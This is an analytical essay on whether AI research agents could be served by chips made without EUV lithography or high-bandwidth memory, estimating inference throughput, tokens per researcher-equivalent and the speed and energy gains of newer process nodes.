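# Running AI researchers on older process nodes and specialised inference chips

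## What limits the supply of AI chips, and what inference asks of a chip

AI systems built on large language models do research by generating tokens, units of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. This is how they write code, plan experiments, read the results and work out what to try next. Doing more research this way requires generating more tokens, which takes more chips or better ones.

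The chips that serve the strongest models in 2026 depend on two scarce things: extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints the finest layers of their processors, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies those processors with data. Other chips do without one or the other. Some are made in older factories, some only run trained models, and some hold a whole model in memory on the processor. If models can do AI research by generating tokens, whether that work needs leading-edge chips depends on why those chips are scarce and on what a chip does when it generates a token.

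### Process nodes and EUV

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, name their nodes in nanometres, such as 14 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. The number no longer matches a dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer generation, with smaller transistors that use less energy per operation.

To make a chip, a foundry projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, etches the pattern, and repeats this layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm, and the 193 nm kind can print features of 38 nm, according to *Light and lasers*, an explainer from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, roughly 14 times shorter than 193 nm. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* calls it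 the enabling technique for the 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes, and ASML is the only company that makes the machines. A factory without EUV can still draw finer features by splitting one layer into several DUV exposures, a method called multi-patterning, but this adds steps and alignment errors. The older nodes are the 7 nm class and everything before it, which foundries can make with DUV machines, with or without multi-patterning.

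For most of the AI boom, processor wafers were not the scarcest input to AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. The four companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that all the main families of AI accelerator are moving to the 3 nm node of one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC. It estimates AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and projects 86% in 2027, which would leave almost nothing for phones.

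TSMC gives a similar account. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst suggested that demand at 3 nm and below was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the true figure was much larger. The chairman, C.C. Wei, declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". Little had changed by the October call. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports Wei as saying that customers keep raising their orders while TSMC builds, so he cannot tell whether the gap will widen or narrow. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports from the same call that TSMC does not expect volume production of 3 nm chips at its second Arizona fab until the third quarter of 2027, or at an additional fab in Tainan until the first half of 2028.

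This shortage is of finished wafers made with EUV, and neither TSMC nor SemiAnalysis traces it to a lack of EUV machines. Chiam and colleagues blame a lack of cleanroom space, which a foundry must build before it can install any tools. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans.

Any spare capacity on TSMC's mature nodes is poor evidence of spare capacity at 7 nm. Wei said on the July call that the only mature-node products in real shortage were those that AI data centres themselves need, chiefly power-management chips and sensors. The mature nodes he named for the power chips were 90 nm and 180 nm, which are far behind anything a designer would choose for a language model. TSMC classes 7 nm as an advanced node in its accounts, and it shares capacity flexibly among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to get more wafers out.

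### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

A processor sits idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. Ramin Farjadrad, who runs the chip-interconnect company Eliyan, estimates in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that processor performance has risen by almost five orders of magnitude in two decades, while memory bandwidth has risen less than a hundredfold. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall.

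Chips use two main kinds of memory. SRAM consists of transistors on the processor die, so it is very fast, but each bit takes a lot of area. DRAM is far denser but sits on separate chips, so the processor has to fetch data from outside. AI chips rely on a compromise called HBM. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies, place the stack beside the processor, and connect the two with a very wide interface.

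HBM is scarce partly because few firms make it and partly because it uses a lot of wafer capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start up. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with the HBM4 generation arriving in 2026. Each extra HBM stack therefore displaces a larger amount of ordinary DRAM, which is also in short supply. By early 2026 ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers no longer had an obvious reason to shift more wafers to HBM.

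Chip designers have put more memory on each accelerator. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB on the older H200. Epoch AI finds that the four big American designers consumed nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of their chips by the end of that year.

Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports the company's warning that the shortage could run through 2030. SK Hynix has reasons to exaggerate the shortage, since it sells memory and its shares had lost about half their value since mid-year on fears that AI spending would slow. Better evidence is that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

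Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon wiring called an interposer, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's data show that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, before HBM became the tighter constraint. Accounts of 2026 conflict. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that packaging was tight but easing, since TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply could fill. In July Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed rivals who might take on some of the work. His statement deserves more weight because it is later and he runs TSMC. An accelerator without HBM would at least not need the packaging capacity used to attach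 HBM.

### How a language model reads and writes

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Running a trained model is called inference. For each token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by weights, which it must first move from memory to its arithmetic units.

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are already known, so it can read the weights from memory once for thousands of tokens. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must read the weights from memory again at every step.

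To generate each new token, the chip also has to read data about the earlier text, because models use a mechanism called attention, in which each token draws on those before it. To avoid recomputing this data, the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token the model reads or writes.

Operators make decode more efficient by serving many requests at once, and the number of requests in progress is called the batch size. A single read of the weights can advance every request in the batch by one token, so larger batches need fewer weight reads per token. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache reads per token, because each request has its own cache.

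### How many tokens a rack can write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) quantifies this description for the model Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked GPUs with 13.4 TB of HBM. It can read 576 TB of data per second from that memory and perform 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are used to produce each token. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 GB. In the base case, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

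The calculation rests on one simplification. Moving data and doing arithmetic can happen at the same time, so a stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

Prefill requires one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token. For 8,000 tokens, this takes about 0.7 ms of the rack's time, and attention brings the total to roughly 1 ms per user. Moving the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or about 0.9 ms, but happens only once for the whole batch, so arithmetic is the limit when the batch has more than about one user.

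In decode, by contrast, data movement takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size. Each step takes 0.9 ms to read all the weights, plus about 0.0005 ms per user to read that user's KV cache of roughly 280 MB. Over a 1,000-token answer, for a batch of B users, data movement takes 868 + 0.5B ms, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.5B ms. (An earlier passage in the same article has 0.3B, but the final sums use 0.5B.) With 100 users, the arithmetic units would be busy for only about 5% of each decode step.

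Operators do not leave them idle. In a technique called chunked prefill, the rack uses spare arithmetic during decode to start on the next batch of prompts. The two stages then overlap, and the time for a full cycle is the larger of total arithmetic and total data movement:

cycle time ≈ max(1.5B ms, 869 ms + 0.5B ms)

The two sides are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, each added user adds little time, because the rack has to read the weights anyway and all users share that read. The formula gives about 109,000 output tokens per second for 100 users and about 667,000 for 870. Beyond 870, total output per second stops rising and each user waits longer.

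Decode is limited by memory, but a busy rack that does both prefill and decode is, in the ideal case, limited by arithmetic. Two-thirds of that arithmetic is prefill, the processing of prompts. A chip made without leading-edge transistors would therefore suit decode if it had plenty of bandwidth, even if its arithmetic were weak, but it would need help with prefill.

Two further techniques reduce memory traffic by doing more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which saves a lot of bandwidth but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic in decode. Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI credits it with a threefold gain in decode and a 1.6 to 2-fold gain overall. It helps only when some of the chip's arithmetic capacity would otherwise be idle, so both techniques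 favour chips with spare arithmetic capacity.

Real racks fall short of their specifications. A fuller version of the calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives about 610,000 tokens per second (640,000 elsewhere in the article). Epoch AI then fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core architecture, and found that Nvidia systems reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. This lowers the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens per second per rack, or about 5,600 per GPU. Low bandwidth efficiency and the fixed delay both raise the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, while speculative decoding lowers it, so the figure of 870 users applies only to the idealised rack. The 400,000 figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest benchmark runs used much less than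 a full rack.

Multiplied across the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, the model gives these totals:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

These racks hold only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the totals are not an upper limit. The fortyfold drop from the first row to the last matters because research agents work with long contexts. Agentic coding requests already average about 25,000 input tokens, and coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

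The attention arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input length, which is why the crossover drops from 870 users to 130 at 25,000 tokens. The KV cache grows in proportion to the context length. At 128,000 tokens it takes up about 4.5 GB per user, so the caches of roughly 110 users generate as much memory traffic at each step as all the weights.

Epoch AI's model treats every request as a single turn in which the whole input is read afresh. An AI researcher usually returns to a transcript it has mostly processed before, so an operator who has kept the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. That reduces the arithmetic but not the cache reads. The fortyfold fall is therefore probably too steep for such an agent, and its work is probably more memory-bound than the model implies. Epoch AI describes long-context requests as more deeply memory-bound, which fits the returning agent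 better than it fits the model's own assumptions.

Inference capacity for a fixed model and context length is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI's rough proxies for demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is loose because we don't know how large the models that process those tokens are, but such a gap is a good reason to look for chips outside the usual supply chain.

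### Older, inference-only, SRAM-heavy and wafer-scale chips

Discussions of such chips often conflate four ideas. One is the *older-node* chip, which a foundry can print without EUV. The term refers only to how the chip is manufactured, so a 7 nm processor can still use stacks of HBM. In that case it avoids the shortage of EUV capacity but not the shortage of HBM.

An *inference-only* chip leaves out features that only training needs. Its designers may have used the savings to add memory or arithmetic units, or to lower the price. Inference-only chips can differ in process node and type of memory, and one can be made on a 3 nm process and use HBM.

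*SRAM-heavy* chips hold much or all of the model in SRAM on the processor die. If everything fits, including the KV caches, they need no HBM. But each SRAM cell uses six transistors, made on the same wafers as the arithmetic units, so such a chip needs EUV at 3 nm as much as a GPU does. Its designers have less reason to use the newest node, though. Gopi Ranganathan of the chip-design software company Cadence says in Semiconductor Engineering that SRAM cells gain less than 15% in density at 2 nm and below, whereas each generation from 65 nm to 5 nm brought 50% to 100%. An SRAM-heavy chip can therefore hold nearly as much memory at 5 nm as at newer nodes, but far less at 14 nm.

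A *wafer-scale* chip is a single processor made from a whole wafer. Foundries normally cut a wafer into dozens or hundreds of dies, but the American company Cerebras keeps it whole to put more memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The term refers to the chip's size, so a wafer-scale chip can be made with or without EUV.

One product can fit several of these descriptions, but only the first concerns EUV. A chip without HBM can still require TSMC's scarcest wafers, which Nvidia also needs.

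### The bypass argument

The case for producing AI research labour outside the leading edge has four premises.

1. **Decode is limited by memory, not by transistors.** Writing tokens keeps a chip waiting for weights and KV caches, so a chip with fewer or slower transistors could write them nearly as fast if its memory kept up.
2. **Bandwidth can be had without HBM.** The data could come from SRAM spread over many chips or a whole wafer, from large amounts of ordinary DRAM, or from circuits with the weights built in.
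3. **Older fabs can make such chips in volume.** Lines without EUV exist, yield well enough, and have or could add the capacity for a useful number of AI processors.
4. **The extra energy and capital are affordable.** Older transistors use more electricity per operation and a system may need many more chips, but the research is worth more than the added cost.

If all four premises hold, neither EUV nor HBM firmly limits the supply of AI research labour. But some could hold without the others. For example, a chip that satisfied the first two but was made on a 3 nm process would avoid the memory shortage but not the wafer shortage.

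## How many tokens make one researcher-equivalent

The bypass argument is about research labour, but chips produce tokens. Estimating how much labour a chip could supply therefore requires knowing how many tokens a day of research takes. Published figures differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they count different things.

### Workers, copies, agent-hours and brains

A researcher-equivalent is the inference needed to do the work one human researcher does in an eight-hour working day, on tasks the AI can do. The unit doesn't depend on how long the AI takes, so a system that finishes the day's work in 20 minutes and one that needs all night each supply one researcher-equivalent.

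Counting only tasks the AI can do is a large restriction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. A thousand researcher-equivalents could therefore write a lot of code and analysis without being able to replace a thousand researchers.

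Forecasts of AI labour often count model copies instead. A copy is one running instance of a model, and how much work it does depends on how fast it runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, those copies might do as much thinking as 50 million people.

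Agent-hours measure how long agents run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Those agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. But an agent may do several hours of human work in one hour, or spend that hour waiting for a program to finish.

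A human-brain-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing power of a human brain, often estimated at 10^15 operations per second. Forecasters divide a company's computing power by this estimate to count its brain-equivalents. The estimate is very uncertain, and even with an exact figure we would not know how much computing a language model needs for a given task.

### Epoch AI's estimate

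*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, October 2025) is the most explicit attempt to convert tokens into workers.

They first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated each day. They put OpenAI's inference hardware at 480,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. After an allowance for idle capacity, this hardware could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they multiplied 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API), which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two methods, they settled on a median of 19 trillion.

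Denain and colleagues then needed the number of tokens in a human working day. People think at around 380 words per minute, which over eight hours comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Using that figure directly would treat a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought, which they saw no good reason to assume.

The second method used tasks, mostly in software, from METR, a group that measures AI agents against the time people need for the same work. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

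| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Computing power of the brain | none | about 100,000 |

Combining the first two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The brain-based method gives about 70 times fewer than the median. (The article puts the gap at 500-fold, probably a remnant of an earlier version, since its abstract still gives tens of millions of workers.)

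The worker totals are already out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agentic work has grown much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. The number of tokens per day of work carries over to other chips, and the METR method is the better guide to it because it starts from tokens that a model actually used. Its low case is 0.8 million tokens per researcher-equivalent and its high case is 8 million. Denain and colleagues price all of these as output tokens, so both cases count what the model writes, including reasoning that the user never sees.

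The low case averages 28 tokens per second over eight hours, and the high case averages 278. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable, and several leading models ran close to that in spring 2026. At that speed, the low case is roughly one agent writing almost without pause for a working day, and the high case is about eight such agents.

Both cases may underestimate the tokens needed for real research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than those of a professional who knows the project. Its tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and agents do worse on messy tasks. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that length, an agent needs two attempts per success on average, which doubles the tokens,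 and somebody has to recognise the failures.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In late March the median was $14 a day, according to Tunguz, an investor who read the figure off OpenAI's chart.

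OpenAI also counts running time, with eight hours of an agent running as one agent-workday. Its research organisation as a whole uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the ratio was below one.

An agent-workday at OpenAI is closer to a day of an assistant's time, plus some of a colleague's time, so this does not amount to 3.1 extra researchers per person. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, while people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

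### Dollars, output tokens and total tokens

The number of researcher-equivalents $600 buys depends on the types of tokens used. An agent works in many short steps, such as reading a file or running a test. At each step it sends the model the whole transcript again as input, and the provider charges less for the part already in the KV cache. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 are $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens.

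Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, counted 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen, so a total token count mainly measures rereading.

The proportion varies a great deal. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens per output token for coding agents, with 80% of the input cached. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, find a ratio of about 300 to 1 in their firm's own use of Claude Code, with over 90% cached. This brings the average price down to $0.99 per million tokens. If OpenAI's models cost the same as Opus 4.7, the median researcher's $600 a day would buy the following:

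| Input tokens per output token | Total tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 260 million | 10 million |
| 300 | 600 million | 2 million |

The second row has more than twice as many tokens in total but only a fifth of the output. Measured against the low and high cases, $600 corresponds to between a quarter of a researcher-equivalent and about twelve.

Dividing 2 to 10 million output tokens by 3.1 agent-workdays gives 0.6 to 3.2 million per agent-workday, which mostly falls within the range from METR's tasks. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, and a few heavy users probably pull average spending well above $600. But it comes from 2026 models doing real research, and it gives no reason to abandon the METR range, which rests on GPT-5.

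API spending also overstates the hardware needed to serve the tokens. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on inference above 70%. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, implies a higher margin, as it estimates an average price of $1.2 to $1.9 per million tokens against a cost of about $0.2. If OpenAI's margins are similar, a dollar of API usage represents between 10 and 30 cents of serving cost. Some usage also produces no useful work. SemiAnalysis describes employees who had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens and climb an internal ranking.

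Output tokens are the best of these measures for comparing chips, since each one requires a pass through the model. But the count should be given with a context length, because a rack generates far fewer output tokens when requests are long.

### Do harder tasks need more tokens per hour of work?

A fixed number of tokens per day of work would be a poor unit if the number actually needed varied a lot from one model to the next, or from easy tasks to hard ones. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether it does.

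Nishball and colleagues write that tasks which once took tens of person-hours now take minutes and a few dollars' worth of tokens. At their prices and ratios, $5 buys about 17,000 output tokens. If those tokens covered 20 hours of human work, even the low case would be more than a hundred times too high.

SemiAnalysis's own spending suggests that such tasks are unusual. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, which costs about $5,000. If every $5 bought 20 hours of work, each employee would get 20,000 hours of labour a month, equal to more than a hundred full-time staff. The cheap tasks are probably the firm's best cases, and much of the other spending must go on work that needs far more tokens or yields much less.

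In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that work becomes more expensive per hour as tasks get longer. He calculated hourly costs from a METR chart by dividing spending by time horizon. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 per human hour of work for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer, and o3 reached $350 an hour.

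Ord cautions that METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that these estimates could be several times too high. Dividing a model's budget by two hours also overstates the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task, because a model reaches a two-hour horizon partly by solving some much longer tasks, which the budget has to cover as well.

Prices have also fallen since. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the decline in the cost of a given level of performance at about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. That decline may reflect cheaper tokens rather than fewer of them. These objections do not undermine Ord's observation that a model's returns diminish as it nears its limit. This matters for research because the valuable problems tend to lie near that limit. Routine coding probably belongs at or below the low case, and difficult research near the high case, if agents can do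 such research at all.

METR's "expenditure horizon" illustrates the diminishing returns. METR defined it in July 2026 as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% cut in time takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's reading of the submitted code. It then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each over five days.

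GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up on retesting, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, and Opus 4.8 had the highest. Its final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of that gain. The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on the assumed cost of a 1% speedup by a human. If that cost is only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

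These models are several releases old, and METR measured agents working alone, not people working with agents. But the shape of the curve is a reason to be careful about adding up researcher-equivalents. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then mostly adjusted settings, so a second run of the same agent would largely have repeated the first. Researcher-equivalents are therefore most useful when they are spread across different problems.

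### Thinking and experiments

AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a chip that only generates tokens may be unable to run them. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. If that held for research in general, free tokens would lower the total cost by only 10% to 30%, and general-purpose GPUs would still be the scarce resource.

METR thinks its agents used experiments inefficiently because they always had 32 H100s available. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." NanoGPT is a favourable case, though, since a training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that the value of a new pretraining method for a leading model may only become clear after millions of dollars of computing.

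OpenAI's figures suggest that thinking and experiments grow together. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, while agents were writing more of the code. However, OpenAI's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

However, some experiments include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, which is ordinary token generation. A grader scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight and training on it takes about six, so if the system trains once on everything the model writes, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share of chip time is larger because decode leaves arithmetic units idle. If generation used 10% of a chip's peak arithmetic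 and training used 40%, generation would take 57% of the time.

Inference chips could take over that part if they can load new weights often, since the model changes throughout training. This rules out chips with weights fixed in the circuits. Weight updates and pretraining experiments would stay on GPUs.

Inference chips could also help indirectly by freeing GPUs. Denain and colleagues estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference in 2025. Moving all of that inference to other chips would have left about 80% more computing power for training and experiments, assuming the freed GPUs suited that work. OpenAI redirected computing power easily in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The share of GPUs used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed GPUs went to other models.

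I think cheap tokens therefore relieve the shortage of researchers but not the shortage of compute for experiments. They help most in research where experiments are small, such as work on inference software or evaluations, and least in pretraining.

### When speed is worth paying for

Ten agents at normal speed and one agent at ten times the speed supply the same number of researcher-equivalents, but they are not interchangeable. The ten agents can try ten ideas at once, but only the faster agent can shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

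The gain from speed depends on how much of a project's time goes on generating tokens. If that share is *f* and tokens come *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project spends half its time generating tokens, a chip that generates them ten times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster, and no chip could make it more than twice as fast. If generation takes 90% of the time, the same chip makes the project 5.3 times faster. An agent that spends most of the day waiting for training runs gains little.

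Providers already charge more for speed. Nishball and colleagues report that the fast version of Opus costs six times as much as the regular one, and SemiAnalysis puts the priority tier of GPT-5.5 at 2.5 times the standard rate. The premium is easiest to justify when it keeps something more expensive than the model from sitting idle, such as a researcher waiting for an answer or a cluster with no experiment to run.

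Suppose a run like METR's costs $10,000, with $2,000 spent on tokens and $8,000 on the H100s, which the agent holds for the full five days. Paying six times as much for tokens to speed up the run would add $10,000, which is more than shorter rental could save. Paying 2.5 times as much would add $3,000 and break even if the run were about 38% shorter. If the same agent held ten times as much hardware, the sixfold token price would break even if the run were an eighth shorter.

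## How much speed and energy a newer process node buys

A chip made without EUV has larger transistors, which switch more slowly and use more energy per switch. The slower switching slows a program only while the transistors are the bottleneck. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* by Michael Davies and Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, tries to measure how much a finer node speeds up AI programs when the chip's design stays the same, and how far a better design on an old node can make up the difference.

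### What changes between 12 nm and 3 nm

Davies and Sankaralingam start from these estimates, in which every figure is relative to 12 nm:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
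| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Delay is the time a signal takes to pass through a circuit. If the power row assumes a fixed clock speed, as the article's method suggests, it also gives the energy per operation.

Foundries can make 7 nm chips without EUV, so the disadvantage of going without it is the gap between 7 nm and 3 nm. By these figures, a 7 nm circuit uses 1.4 times as much energy as the same circuit at 3 nm, takes up 2.9 times the area and is 1.6 times slower. Its transistors cost 24% more. A 12 nm circuit uses 2.3 times as much energy as the 3 nm version and takes up seven times the area, and its transistors cost twice as much.

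The columns for 5 nm and 3 nm are the weakest. They are based on a 2017 paper whose scaling equations stop at 7 nm and a 2019 news article about the cost of Apple's chips, which appeared before either node was in volume production. The rows are also inconsistent, since multiplying wafer price by area gives a cost per transistor of 0.37 at 3 nm, not the 0.50 listed. Current prices do not resolve this. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays reports of both $20,000 and $25,000–27,000 for a 3 nm wafer, a gap as large as the table's price difference between 5 nm and 3 nm.

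### From faster transistors to faster programs

Davies and Sankaralingam divide a program's running time into three parts. Bandwidth-bound operations wait for memory, compute-bound operations wait for arithmetic, and latency-bound operations are too small to keep either busy. If *r* is each part's share of the time on the old chip and *s* is how much faster the new chip does it, the whole program speeds up by

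speed-up = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, they set the values as follows:

- **s_c = 14.5.** The new chip fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and runs it 2.165 times faster.
- **s_bw = 1.** Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the processor's node, since even 16 nm chips can connect to HBM.
- **s_l ≈ 2.6.** Extra area helps small operations only a little, so the gain is roughly the square root of 6.7.

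Their figures for language models are 64% compute-bound, 10% latency-bound and the remaining 26% bandwidth-bound:

speed-up = 1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 / (0.260 + 0.044 + 0.038) ≈ 2.9

Three doublings of density under Moore's law would imply an eightfold gain. The gain is smaller because the quarter of the work limited by bandwidth takes as long as before and now makes up three-quarters of the total time.

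Even the figure of 2.9 overstates the newer node's advantage in one respect. A chip with 6.7 times as many transistors, each using 0.43 times the power, would draw 2.9 times as much power at the old clock speed and over six times as much at the new clock speed. Few designers could therefore make full use of both the extra transistors and the higher clock speed.

The 64% figure is an odd choice because it describes a hypothetical 3 nm GPU, while the formula uses shares from the old chip. The article also gives shares for Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip. Training the language model BERT on the V100 was 72% compute-bound and 25% bandwidth-bound, for which the formula gives 3.2. The conclusion still holds, but 2.9 is not an upper limit. The V100's shares for the article's other programs give gains from 1.7, for an image classifier, to about 4.5, for speech recognition.

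To check the formula, Davies and Sankaralingam predicted how much faster six programs would run on the A100, a 7 nm GPU, than on the V100. The formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 times for BERT, and they measured 2.1. Four other predictions were within 0.3 of the measurement, but for a recommendation system the formula predicted 1.8 and they measured 1.2. None of the six predictions was too low. The test supports the formula but not the table of transistor gains, because the predictions used the two GPUs' actual arithmetic speed and bandwidth. For purely compute-bound work, those specifications give a speedup of 2.6 times, while the table would give 3.4.

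### Decode and prefill gain differently

BERT reads a whole passage in parallel and does not write text, so it resembles prefill more than decode. If decode spends 90% of its time on memory and 10% on arithmetic, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm gives

speed-up = 1 / (0.90/1 + 0.10/14.5) ≈ 1.1

The same formula also covers the step from 7 nm to 3 nm, for which the table implies 4.7 times as much arithmetic:

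| Work | Bandwidth-bound | Compute-bound | Gain, 12 to 3 nm | Gain, 7 to 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode-like | 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The article's language model | 26% | 64% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Prefill-like | 10% | 90% | 6.2 | 3.4 |

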